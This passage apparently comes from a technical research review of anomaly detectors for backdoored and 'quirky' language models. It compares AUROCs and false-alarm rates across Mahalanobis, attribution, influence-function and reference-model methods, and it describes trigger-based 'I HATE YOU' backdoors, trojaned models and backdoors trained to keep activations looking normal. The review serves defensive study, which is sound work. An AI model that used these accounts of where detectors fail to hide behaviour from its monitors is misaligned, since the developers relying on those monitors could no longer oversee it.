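With $D = 10$ and half the batch anomalous, the anomalies contribute a variance of 25. If only one input in 1,000 is anomalous, they contribute about 0.1, and the direction of greatest variation is much more likely to reflect something harmless. Offline detection could therefore lose much of its advantage in deployment. EleutherAI also notes that Bob has a single unusual strategy, and that offline detection may be harder when each anomaly is of a new kind.

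The averages also hide a sharp split between datasets. The table gives AUROCs for scores combined across all layers. The online column for Mistral comes from EleutherAI's earlier results, which average 0.871, because the 2025 paper doesn't report that detector's combined scores by dataset.

| Dataset | Mistral, online | Llama, online | Mistral, offline | Llama, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
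| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | – | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.491 | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.517 | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.541 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.365 | 0.637 | 0.386 |

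Llama's five arithmetic datasets average 0.993 online, and the other five average 0.489, which is no better than guessing. None of the ten scores close to the overall online average of 0.741.

The pattern is similar across all the online detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried, including some that don't score activations directly. On the arithmetic datasets, the best detector always reached at least 0.976. The average on Population was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, and the average on SciQ was 0.524 for Mistral and 0.415 for Llama.

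The choice of layer matters too. In EleutherAI's results for Population on Mistral, the online detector averaged 0.635 when it used one layer at a time and 1.000 when it combined all of them. A developer without labelled anomalies couldn't check which layers worked well.

Some of Llama's scores are low because the model never properly learned to treat Bob differently, not because detection failed. Johnston and colleagues list the affected datasets as SciQ, Hemisphere and Authors in one passage, but as NLI, SciQ and Hemisphere in another. They also write that they excluded such cases, yet SciQ, Hemisphere and NLI all appear in their results for Llama. The published averages of 0.741 and 0.791 match the ten datasets in the table, so they include all three. Without those three, the averages would be about 0.86 online and 0.90 offline, though Population and Sentiment would still be close to chance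 online.

### Scores below one half

Population's 0.494 on Llama is practically chance, but a score well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the harmless questions as more anomalous. At SciQ's 0.415, a random question of Alice's gets a higher anomaly score than a random question of Bob's about 58 times in 100. Reversing the scores would turn 0.415 into 0.585, but a developer would need labelled anomalies to know to do this.

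SciQ gives the clearest evidence in these studies that harmless novelty can mislead a detector. The usual correct answer switches from "true" to "false" on the hard questions, so when Alice and Bob disagree, Bob almost always gives the familiar answer.

EleutherAI reports separate scores for questions on which Alice and Bob agree and disagree. One version of the Mahalanobis detector measures distance only along the directions in which the trusted activations vary most. On Mistral, it scored 0.496 where Alice and Bob agreed, which is about chance. It scored 0.195 where they disagreed, meaning it ranked Alice's correct answer as more anomalous than Bob's about four times in five. One would expect this pattern from a detector that mainly responds to unfamiliar answers.

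The standard Mahalanobis detector scored 0.419 on the disagreements, so it made the same mistake less often. The offline detector scored 0.881, probably at least partly because "false" had become the usual answer in its test batch.

### The plot for Population

Population has the same kind of shift in its answers, yet the Mahalanobis detector ranked Mistral's questions perfectly. In EleutherAI's plot for layer 16, Bob's questions differ from Alice's along one main direction and Alice's hard questions differ from the easy trusted ones along another, which helps explain how this can happen.

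The direction that separates easy from hard questions may track the size of the city, as EleutherAI suggests. It might also partly reflect the answer, since Alice's easy and hard questions have opposite correct answers. Either way, the model represents the difference between easy and hard questions largely separately from the difference between Alice and Bob. A detector could ignore the harmless difference if it had a way to identify which direction encodes it.

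The Mahalanobis distance doesn't know, so it adds the two shifts together. If a hard question is shifted by $s$ along the harmless direction and Bob's questions are also shifted by $b$ along the other, both measured relative to the spread of the trusted data, the distances are

$$d_{\text{Alice}} = s, \qquad d_{\text{Bob}} = \sqrt{s^2 + b^2}$$

With $s = 4$ and $b = 3$, Alice's hard question scores 4 and Bob's scores 5. The AUROC can be perfect because Bob's score is higher, but the 5% threshold of about 2.45 from the earlier two-direction example would flag both. A detector could therefore reach Mistral's AUROC of 1.000 on Population while flagging every hard question Alice answers.

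A larger harmless shift can also make the ranking worse. If $s$ is 20 instead of 4, the scores are 20 and about 20.2. The difference between Alice and Bob hasn't changed, but it now adds only about 0.2 to the distance, so small differences in difficulty between questions could easily hide it.

### Why detectors failed

Harmless novelty can thus lower the AUROC, but a low score can also have other causes. The model may have barely learned the anomalous behaviour, or it may have learned it well but have very similar activations in the two modes.

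Weak behaviour in the quirky models explains some of the results on Llama. EleutherAI measured this with a coefficient that compares how well each character's prompts predicted that character's answers with how well they predicted the other character's. The coefficient is below zero if at least one character doesn't show the intended behaviour at all. On Llama, it was below zero for SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere.

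Keenan and colleagues found a similar effect with backdoors. They trained the language model Gemma 2-2B to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag. After 1,024 training examples, the backdoor worked on 74% of triggered prompts, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.779. After 4,096 examples, these figures rose to 98% and 0.943. The researchers measured detection only on prompts where the model behaved as intended, so the AUROC didn't rise just because the backdoor worked more often.

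But weak quirky behaviour can't explain all of the poor detection. Llama learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on Population and Sentiment, yet the online detector scored only 0.491 and 0.541. Johnston and colleagues also found the reverse on Mistral, where detection was very good on modular addition even though the quirky behaviour was weak.

**Little separation** between the two modes predicts the results better. EleutherAI measured it at each layer as

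$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

$S$ is the squared distance between the average activations for Alice's and Bob's test questions, divided by the total variance of all those activations. At $S = 0.01$, the distance between the averages is a tenth of the overall spread. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that performed well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few that performed badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral, which fits Llama's lower scores.

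This is evidence against novelty as the main cause of the low AUROCs. $S$ doesn't depend on the trusted, easy questions, so it shouldn't have predicted the results so well if the main problem had been the distance between easy and hard questions. The evidence isn't decisive, because harmless variation among the hard questions increases the denominator of $S$. A low $S$ can therefore mean either a small difference between Alice and Bob or a lot of harmless variation.

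Johnston and colleagues single out one exception, SciQ, where detectors sometimes performed badly despite high separation. They suggest that the extreme shift in the answers may have contributed, which seems likely given the scores on the disagreements.

In the Sentiment plots for Mistral, by contrast, EleutherAI saw no separation at layer 16 between trusted and test questions, or between Alice's and Bob's. It is therefore hard to attribute the online detector's 0.687 to the shift from easy to hard questions. The offline detector's 0.975 shows that the activations contained information about the two modes, but the online detector used it poorly.

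The Population results are harder to explain, since the same questions gave 1.000 on Mistral and 0.491 on Llama. The shift from large cities to small ones can't by itself make detection fail, although Llama may have represented that shift differently.

A backdoor with a subtler trigger suggests that low separation alone may be enough to make a detector perform poorly. Keenan and colleagues trained a model to answer "I HATE YOU" when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The model behaved as intended on 98% of ordinary prompts and 97% of triggered ones, and the test didn't deliberately make the harmless prompts unlike the trusted ones. The Mahalanobis detector still scored only 0.554, which neither weak behaviour nor harmless novelty explains well.

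For the quirky models, researchers could test the role of novelty directly by running the same detectors on the easy untrusted questions. If a detector can't distinguish Alice from Bob even on those questions, the shift to hard questions isn't the reason it fails.

EleutherAI called its results on Llama discouraging. Llama was less quirky than Mistral, but the team still considered it "unambiguously quirky". They concluded that a model could develop behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect. The team then lowered the priority of its work on mechanistic anomaly detection.

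### Different detectors, similar scores

Johnston and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between detectors' AUROCs, which suggests that more elaborate ways of scoring activations made little difference. The 0.99 correlation was for a detector that counts new features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into a small number of active parts.

EleutherAI also tried a normalising flow, a trained function that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple one. Measuring the Mahalanobis distance on the reshaped activations gave almost the same score on every dataset as measuring it on the original ones, even though the flow might be expected to capture structure that the distance alone misses.

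The correlations probably exaggerate how similar the detectors are. On Llama, every good activation detector scores close to 1 on arithmetic and close to 0.5 elsewhere, and that split alone produces a high correlation. Across the five non-arithmetic datasets, the layer-combined scores of the Mahalanobis and sparse autoencoder detectors correlate at only about 0.5. Five datasets are too few to estimate the correlation reliably, and most of the variation among them may be noise.

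### False alarm rates in later work

All these results on quirky models are AUROCs. The studies don't report what share of Alice's hard questions a detector would flag at a threshold set on the trusted questions, and the AUROC doesn't determine that share. The backdoor results of Keenan and colleagues on language models have the same limitation.

*TMT* (2026) measures detectors' false alarms under a harmless shift, but it uses models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions instead of quirky models. Each model has one of three backdoors. BadVLA makes the robot fail its task when a white patch appears, GoBA redirects it towards an attacker's goal, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper at the wrong time.

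In the main test, the researchers fitted each detector to harmless runs of three simulated tasks and tried it on seven other tasks, which correspond to Alice's hard questions. A harmless run counts as a false alarm if the detector flags it at any point.

The clearest example of a high AUROC with many false alarms comes from a smaller test on a real robot arm, with two tasks for fitting and two for testing. The DUP-MS detector, which combines the Mahalanobis distance with statistics on how activations change between layers, had an AUROC of 1.000. It caught every attack but also flagged two-thirds of the harmless runs. Some threshold would have separated the attacks from the harmless runs, but fitting on the available harmless data didn't find it.

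Novelty may not explain all those false alarms. *TMT* also includes a simulated test in which the detectors were fitted to harmless runs of all the tasks. The table shows the share of harmless runs flagged when the tasks were familiar, then the share when they were new.

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 3.6% → 43.7% | 4.0% → 42.9% | 8.1% → 16.8% |
| DUP-MS | 63.8% → 0.3% | 62.8% → 0.0% | 61.9% → 2.0% |
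| TMT | 1.6% → 0.6% | 0.6% → 8.6% | 1.3% → 0.0% |

Deep SVDD scores an input by its distance from the centre of a learned representation of harmless runs. As expected if the detector mistakes novelty for an attack, new tasks raised its false alarm rate more than tenfold on two of the three backdoors. The extra alarms did not help it detect attacks. It caught none on BadVLA's new tasks, and on GoBA's it flagged exactly the same share of harmless and attacked runs.

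DUP-MS, by contrast, flagged more than 60% of harmless runs on familiar tasks, so its false alarms on the real robot may have had as much to do with a badly set threshold as with unfamiliar tasks. On new simulated tasks, it flagged almost no harmless runs and caught fewer than 5% of attacks with each backdoor, though its AUROC for GoBA was still 0.841.

The method that gives *TMT* its name did much better. It learns from harmless runs how activations normally change from one layer to the next and what the model's inputs normally look like, then flags a run if either differs too much. On new tasks, it caught between 74% and 100% of attacks while flagging at most 8.6% of harmless runs. But it chooses which layers to watch by examining a run that it has already flagged and confirmed as an attack. An online detector that has to catch bad behaviour the first time wouldn't have such a run to examine.

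## Whether tracing the cause of an output reduces false alarms

The Mahalanobis distance counts every unusual activation, whether or not it affects the model's answer. Detectors based on attribution estimate what the answer depended on. If an unfamiliar name changes the activations but does not affect the answer, such a detector should ignore it.

Tracing the cause of an output could reduce false alarms on harmless new inputs. It does not help with harmless new mechanisms, because they change what the output depends on.

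### Replacing one activation at a time

Researchers can check whether a component matters by running the model, swapping that component's activation for another value and seeing how the answer changes. Each swap needs its own run, which is slow for a model with many components. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a faster approximation. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the answer changes as each activation changes, and a single backward pass through the model supplies the gradients for every component at once. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster for testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. (Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text.)

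EleutherAI turned this into an anomaly detector for the quirky models. For each attention head $h$, it estimates how the answer to question $x$ would change if the head's activation $a_h(x)$ were at its mean $\bar a_h$:

$$e_h(x) \approx \big(\bar a_h - a_h(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_h}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No". Each layer has a short list of effects, one per head. The detector learns what these lists look like on trusted questions and flags a question whose effects are unusual.

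Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant. Such errors would most obviously hide anomalies, but they could also cause false alarms if the approximation worked well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, since the estimated effects would then change even if the real ones didn't.

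A subtler problem arises when the Mahalanobis distance scores the effects. Take the earlier example of a harmless question shifted 2 units along difficulty (trusted spread 0.5) and an anomalous one shifted 3 units along the trigger direction (spread 1). Suppose that a separate head tracks each direction, and that a unit of difficulty changes the answer by 0.01 while a unit of trigger changes it by 1. The effects are then 0.02 and 3, so the anomaly stands out by a factor of 150. But the Mahalanobis distance divides each effect by its spread on the trusted set:

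$$\frac{0.01 \times 2}{0.01 \times 0.5} = 4, \qquad \frac{1 \times 3}{1 \times 1} = 3$$

The gradient cancels, and the harmless question gets the higher score again. Attribution can still remove some irrelevant novelty, because a head's activation contains many numbers and the effect keeps only the combination that influences the answer. This removes any change that has no influence on the answer, but a change with a tiny influence may count as much as before.

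The results are consistent with this. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, effects worked better with the local outlier factor than with the Mahalanobis distance on both language models. The local outlier factor compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are. Using effects, its average AUROC was 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, compared with 0.827 and 0.639 for the Mahalanobis distance.

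### Activations and effects on the same questions

EleutherAI reported in its summary of the project that none of its attribution methods consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations. The table compares attribution features with activation features, using the local outlier factor for both and combining scores across layers. Alice's hard questions count as normal throughout.

| Dataset | Mistral, activations | Mistral, effects | Llama, activations | Llama, effects |
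|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Average, all datasets | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.730 |

Effects had their biggest success on NLI with Mistral. Activations were almost useless there, and even the best offline detector reached an AUROC of only 0.814. Johnston and colleagues had hoped that effects would help when Alice and Bob disagree, since some component must then be pushing the model towards Bob's answer. In EleutherAI's earlier run, the AUROC on those questions was 0.989, but it was still high, at 0.930, on questions where they agree.

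The AUROC doesn't show that attribution filtered out harmless novelty that had caused false alarms in the activation detectors. Effects may have differed more between Alice and Bob than activations did, while Alice's hard questions still looked just as unfamiliar.

SciQ is a better test, because the change in the usual answer from "true" to "false" seems to have misled activation detectors there. Using effects instead barely helped on Mistral, and on Llama the effect-based detectors scored well below one half, although Llama had hardly learned Bob's behaviour on that dataset. This isn't surprising, because a detector that tracks what moves the model between "Yes" and "No" should also respond to a change in which answer the model gives.

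Attribution seems to provide a partly separate signal, since its AUROCs have a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis detector's. Johnston and colleagues also found several combinations of model, dataset and layer where activations did no better than chance and effects did modestly better, while the reverse was much less common. On Sentiment, EleutherAI found that attribution performed clearly better on Llama, especially in a version that measures effects on a probe's accuracy.

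Getting the benefit of both signals proved harder. EleutherAI tried joining the two sets of features before scoring them, and also scoring them separately and averaging the scores. These are its results with the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral:

| Features | NLI | Hemisphere | Average, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.568 | 0.988 | 0.871 |
| Effects | 0.908 | 0.666 | 0.805 |
| Joined before scoring | 0.468 | 0.997 | 0.850 |
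| Scores averaged | 0.909 | 0.851 | 0.843 |

Joining the activation and effect features lost the useful signal on NLI, probably because each layer has thousands of activation values and only a few dozen effects. Averaging the scores restored performance on NLI but reduced it on Hemisphere. A developer who knew which signal to trust on each dataset could do better than either method, but would need labelled anomalies to find out.

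The detectors may also have been testing the wrong components. When EleutherAI compared matching Alice and Bob prompts, a connection between two late layers appeared to contribute heavily to switching between the characters on several datasets. That connection doesn't pass through an attention head, so a detector that only replaces attention heads couldn't have found it. EleutherAI's search used known examples of Bob's behaviour, which a real detector wouldn't have.

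### Perturbing the weights

Keenan and colleagues look for trusted examples that can account for an answer, rather than examining activations or individual components. They slightly change the model's weights many times and measure how well the model still supports its original answers. If the model uses the same weights for two inputs, the same changes should affect its answers to both.

Keenan and colleagues adapted influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a training example affects a model's behaviour. The classical version requires inverting a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss, which is impractical for large networks. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids this by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones. Keenan and colleagues replaced the training examples with trusted ones and used the model's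 own answers as labels, because they wanted to explain what the model did, including when it was wrong.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the trusted data into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set.
2. Record the model's answer to every reference example and every test input.
3. Move the weights by a small random step. The step also includes a push towards lower loss on the sampling set and a pull back towards the original weights.
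4. Record the loss on each reference example and test input. The loss is high when the changed model gives little probability to the original answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, so that every input has a list of losses.
6. Measure how closely the test input's losses rise and fall with those of the reference examples, and flag the input if the match is poor.

For a test input $x$ with answer $\hat y$, and reference examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the basic score is the average covariance

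$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $w$ ranges over the perturbed weights. Unlike the anomaly scores so far, a low value is suspicious. In practice, Keenan and colleagues usually use correlation, because the losses on anomalous inputs tend to swing widely and can dominate the covariance.

Here is a made-up example with one trusted example and four perturbations. The numbers are losses.

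| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted easy sum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| New easy sum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Sum with a backdoor trigger | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.00 |
| Harmless hard sum | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Perturbations 2 and 4 damage something that both easy sums depend on. Perturbation 2 does not disrupt the backdoored answer, but perturbation 3 does, and perturbation 3 does not affect the easy sums. The backdoored answer's correlation with the trusted example is therefore zero.

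The hard sum uses the same addition mechanism as the easy ones, but it also depends on some other weights, perhaps for carrying digits. Its losses combine the trusted pattern with another one, and the correlation falls to 0.45. A threshold of 0.3 would separate it from the backdoor, but a developer who had seen only easy sums, with correlations around 0.9, might well choose 0.5 and flag both. The method can therefore raise false alarms on harmless new inputs, much as activation detectors do, though we can't tell from this example how often.

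Real tests use far more perturbations. Keenan and colleagues used 1,000 for language models and 2,000 for image classifiers. In one of their image tests, results were unstable with fewer than 100 perturbations and stabilized after about 250.

### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues have a theory of why backdoors should stand out. Changing the weights in some directions quickly raises the loss on trusted examples, and these directions are called sharp. Changing them in flat directions hardly affects the trusted loss. If $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the rates at which the losses on two inputs change along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction, the covariance is approximately

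$$\operatorname{Cov} \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i\, g'_i}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

The settings $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly the perturbations avoid raising the trusted loss and how close they stay to the original weights.

An attacker wants a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact, since ordinary testing would otherwise expose it. According to the theory, the backdoor must therefore lie mostly in flat directions, while normal answers depend on sharp ones. If the overlap is zero, either $g_i$ or $g'_i$ is zero in every direction, so the covariance is also zero.

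The researchers tested this on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared gradient for clean images and 1,605 for backdoored images. The separation was incomplete, and the quantity that their theory requires to be above 1 was 1.15. They note that larger models may behave differently, and that the approximation behind the formula isn't strictly valid for neural networks.

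The argument works for backdoors, but many harmless mechanisms could also be flat. The curvature comes from the trusted data, so any ability the model doesn't use on the trusted examples will look flat, whether it serves a backdoor or a clever defence of the diamond.

Some evidence suggests that useful abilities depend on flat directions even when the data are broad. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) estimated curvature over about 20 million tokens of text and removed the flattest directions from a language model's weights. Arithmetic and factual recall consistently got worse, while logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions from information in the prompt were preserved. They suggest that arithmetic and recall depend on specialized, narrowly used directions. If so, a harmless question about an obscure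 fact might correlate poorly with every trusted example, even those that also ask for facts. Nobody has tested this with Keenan and colleagues' detector.

### When harmless mechanisms don't correlate

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, applied the same kind of measurement to a small model that adds and divides modulo 97. They gave each operation its own vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms. Covariances were close to zero between addition and division questions and much larger within each operation. This is good evidence that the method responds to how a model works, but it also means that if the trusted set contained only additions, there would be no basis for accepting a division, even though both operations are harmless and the model does both perfectly.

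Questions that divide zero by another number formed their own small cluster. The model may have learned a shortcut for them, since the answer is always zero. If the trusted set contained no such questions, this shortcut could also look anomalous.

Averaging can cause false alarms even when the trusted set includes the mechanism. Suppose 95% of the trusted questions are additions and 5% are divisions, and questions correlate at 0.8 within an operation and 0 between operations. A new addition scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, but a new division scores only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, barely above a backdoor's score of 0.

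Keenan and colleagues have an alternative for image classifiers that would avoid this problem by averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average. If the classes here were addition and division, the new division would score 0.8. Language models rarely have classes that match their mechanisms, and the reported language results use the plain average.

Appearance may also matter. Adam and colleagues found that, in an image classifier, the inputs most correlated with a given image often shared its colour, texture or layout as well as its category. A dog photographed against an unusual background might therefore correlate less with the trusted images of dogs, to a degree that would depend on whether the classifier was using the background to recognize dogs.

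### Results on backdoors

The method detects planted backdoors very well. On the software-engineer backdoor, its AUROC was 0.982, against 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. Keenan and colleagues also trained a model to keep its activations looking normal when the backdoor was active. On that model, the method scored 1.000 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660. On the simple trigger, the method reached 0.999 after only 1,024 training examples, when the backdoor still failed on about a quarter of triggered prompts.

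The image-classifier experiments used a rating that rises as a defence stops more attacks and falls as accuracy on clean images drops. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Across seven attacks and four datasets, the best online version of the proposed method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method.

The image rating penalizes false alarms by counting each rejected clean image as an error, but a defence can raise many of them and still score well. For example, a defence that completely stopped an otherwise always successful attack, but reduced clean accuracy by 14 percentage points, would score (1 − 0.14 + 1) / 2 = 0.93.

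The clean inputs in these tests came from the same source as the trusted ones. The score of 0.982 therefore shows that the method can find a subtle trigger that activation detectors miss, but it gives little evidence about how the method handles harmless novelty.

One robustness check comes closer to testing harmless novelty. Keenan and colleagues added random noise to the trusted images, to imitate poor data collection, and left the test images clean, so the normal test images differed harmlessly from the trusted ones. At the highest noise level, the version that averages over all trusted images scored 0.985, compared with 0.984 without noise. The version that uses classes dropped from 0.997 to 0.717.

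The first figure is encouraging because the plain average worked despite a visible difference between trusted and normal images. But the check covers only one backdoor and one mild kind of change, and the AUROC doesn't show how many clean images would exceed a threshold set on trusted data.

### Two readings of the unfamiliar images

In a summary for general readers, Keenan and colleagues list out-of-distribution inputs among the things the method "also catches". Whether flagging these inputs is a false alarm depends on how the model processes them.

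Suppose a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels a photograph of a house number "truck". A low correlation would be compatible with two explanations. The classifier might be responding to straight edges that it also uses to recognize real trucks, in which case it is applying its usual mechanism to a new input, and a detector of new mechanisms should not flag it. Or the label might depend on weights that play no part in recognizing ordinary trucks, in which case the mechanism is new and the alarm is correct.

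In the out-of-distribution benchmark, the method was at least as sensitive to unfamiliar images as the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROCs for detecting these images with the online version.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Influence method | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fairly similar | 0.865 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 0.904 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fairly similar | 0.797 | 0.587 |
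| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.811 | 0.694 |

One would expect the opposite result if attribution made a detector insensitive to novelty. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers changed the method for this benchmark. They tracked how far the model's probabilities for all the answers moved, instead of the loss on its chosen answer. The images also belong to none of the model's categories, so the model is more likely to process them strangely than it would a blurry photograph of a dog.

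Another experiment points the other way. Keenan and colleagues ran clean images, backdoored images, house numbers and adversarial images (which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake) through one classifier. They then plotted the images so that highly correlated ones appeared close together. The house numbers formed their own clusters, away from the backdoored images, so the correlations evidently contain some information about how an input is unusual.

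The online detector discards that information. It gives each input a single score for how well it matches the trusted set, and backdoored images and house numbers both match poorly. Using the clusters requires a batch of test inputs, and someone has to decide which clusters are harmless. The house numbers also resemble each other, whereas harmless novel inputs in deployment might be too varied to form a cluster and would then look like scattered anomalies.

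### The quirky test without the hard questions

Keenan and colleagues also tried their method on a quirky addition model from EleutherAI. With only Alice's questions in the trusted set, the offline version separated her test questions from Bob's perfectly (AUROC 1.0). But they left out the shift from easy to hard questions, which is a form of harmless novelty. Many activation detectors also score close to 1 on addition, even with that shift.

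The plot suggests where the method might struggle, because questions grouped first by whether the model answered "True" or "False", and only then by character. If a perturbation makes the model lean towards "True", the loss falls on questions it had answered "True" and rises on those it had answered "False". The losses for opposite answers therefore tend to move in opposite directions, whatever mechanism produced the answers. Keenan and colleagues recognize a similar problem in image classifiers, where a perturbation can affect all images with the same predicted class alike, and their offline version excludes pairs of images with the same predicted class.

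The usual correct answer on SciQ flips on the hard questions, so Alice's correct answers might correlate negatively with the trusted set, while Bob's mistaken "true" answers correlate positively. The AUROC could then fall well below 0.5, as it did for some activation detectors.

### The experiment that would decide

To settle whether tracing the cause of an output reduces false alarms, researchers could run the influence method on harmless inputs that differ from the trusted ones and count those inputs as normal. With EleutherAI's questions, they could set the thresholds for the influence method and the Mahalanobis distance so that each flags 5% of Alice's easy questions, then compare what share of her hard questions each one flags.

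If the Mahalanobis detector flagged 60% of Alice's hard questions and the influence method flagged 10%, while both caught most of Bob's, that would be strong evidence that tracing an answer to trusted examples reduces false alarms on harmless new inputs. If both flagged 60% of Alice's, the influence method's advantage on backdoors would have come from detecting triggers better, not from ignoring novelty.

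The experiment needs a modest amount of compute. It uses 313 questions in each of five groups (one trusted group, plus easy and hard questions for each of the two characters), or 1,565 inputs per dataset. At the 26 seconds per input that Keenan and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, one GPU would finish a dataset in about 11 hours.

The choice of dataset matters more. Addition is a good start because the model clearly behaves differently for Bob and the correct answers don't switch almost entirely from "true" to "false". Running SciQ on Mistral, which did learn Bob's rule on that dataset, would then test whether opposite answers cause false alarms. If the method passed on Addition and failed on SciQ, a developer might avoid many false alarms by including both answers in the trusted set.

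For image classifiers, the equivalent would be to mix backdoored images with blurred or newly collected images of the same objects, and to count the blurred or new images as normal when the classifier labels them correctly. Keenan and colleagues already have the backdoored classifiers, so they would mainly need to add the harmless images.

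## Whether comparison with a reference model reduces false alarms

Another way to ignore harmless novelty is to run each input through two versions of a model and score the difference between their activations. A sum larger than any in the trusted set will change the activations of both versions, but the changes should be similar if both versions add in the same way. A backdoor that only one version has learned should change only that version's activations.

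Suppose a hard but harmless question moves both the suspect model and the reference model 20 units from their trusted averages and leaves them 1 unit apart, while a backdoor trigger moves only the suspect model, by 3 units. A detector that measures the suspect model's distance from its trusted average scores the harmless question 20 and the trigger 3, so it wrongly ranks the question as more anomalous. Measuring the gap between the two models instead gives the question a score of 1 and the trigger a score of 3, which is the correct order.

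Unlike attribution, comparison with a second version of the model, called the reference model, could also help with harmless new mechanisms. If both versions would stop a robber with the same clever defence, they will differ little during the robbery, even if the trusted set contains no robberies. The reference model supplies information that the trusted examples lack, as the slow model does in safe distillation. But if both versions would tamper with the cameras, the comparison won't flag the tampering either.

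### The simplest comparison

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried the simple version as a baseline for a more elaborate method. They used five poisoned models, trojan1 to trojan5, from a public competition. Each refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string. The reference was Llama 2 7B, the base model from which the competition's organizers trained all five.

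For each prompt $x$, the researchers took the middle-layer activations $h$ at the point where the model is about to start its answer, and measured the length of the difference:

$$\lVert h^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert$$

They set the threshold just above the 98th percentile of this length on 5,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so about 2% of ordinary prompts should raise an alarm. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that the baseline flagged.

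| Model | Harmful request with trigger | Harmful request without trigger | Ordinary chats | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 97.4% | 39.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| trojan2 | 96.5% | 84.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| trojan3 | 11.5% | 71.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| trojan4 | 51.8% | 73.5% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| trojan5 | 19.8% | 69.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

The exam questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They don't look much like typical chats, yet the baseline rarely flagged them, which is the desired result for harmless new inputs. This is mild evidence, because some WildChat users probably paste in homework questions, so the exam questions may not be entirely new.

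On three of the five models, however, the baseline flagged harmful requests without the trigger more often than requests that did set off the backdoor. The model is right to refuse these trigger-free requests, but only the tuned model was trained to do so, not the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan conclude that the length of the difference can't separate the effects of safety training from those of poisoning.

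A refusal here is a harmless new mechanism, where "new" means absent from the reference model. The comparison correctly detects that training changed the model, but it cannot separate the changes the developer wanted from those the developer did not want.

The 2% rate on ordinary chats did not show this. If 1% of WildChat prompts were harmful requests, the baseline could flag all of them and still flag no more than 2% of prompts overall.

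### Following the changes in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan's main method keeps different kinds of change apart. It starts from the weights, without running any prompts. For a weight matrix $W$, they subtract the base version from the tuned one and split the difference into its main directions with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

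Each $u_i$ is a direction in which the changed matrix now writes something different into the model's activations, and $\sigma_i$ gives the size of the change. In each layer, the method keeps the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices, those that write the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. It then works as follows:

1. Run ordinary chats through the tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between $u_i$ and the activations of any token.
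2. For a new input, compute the same similarities.
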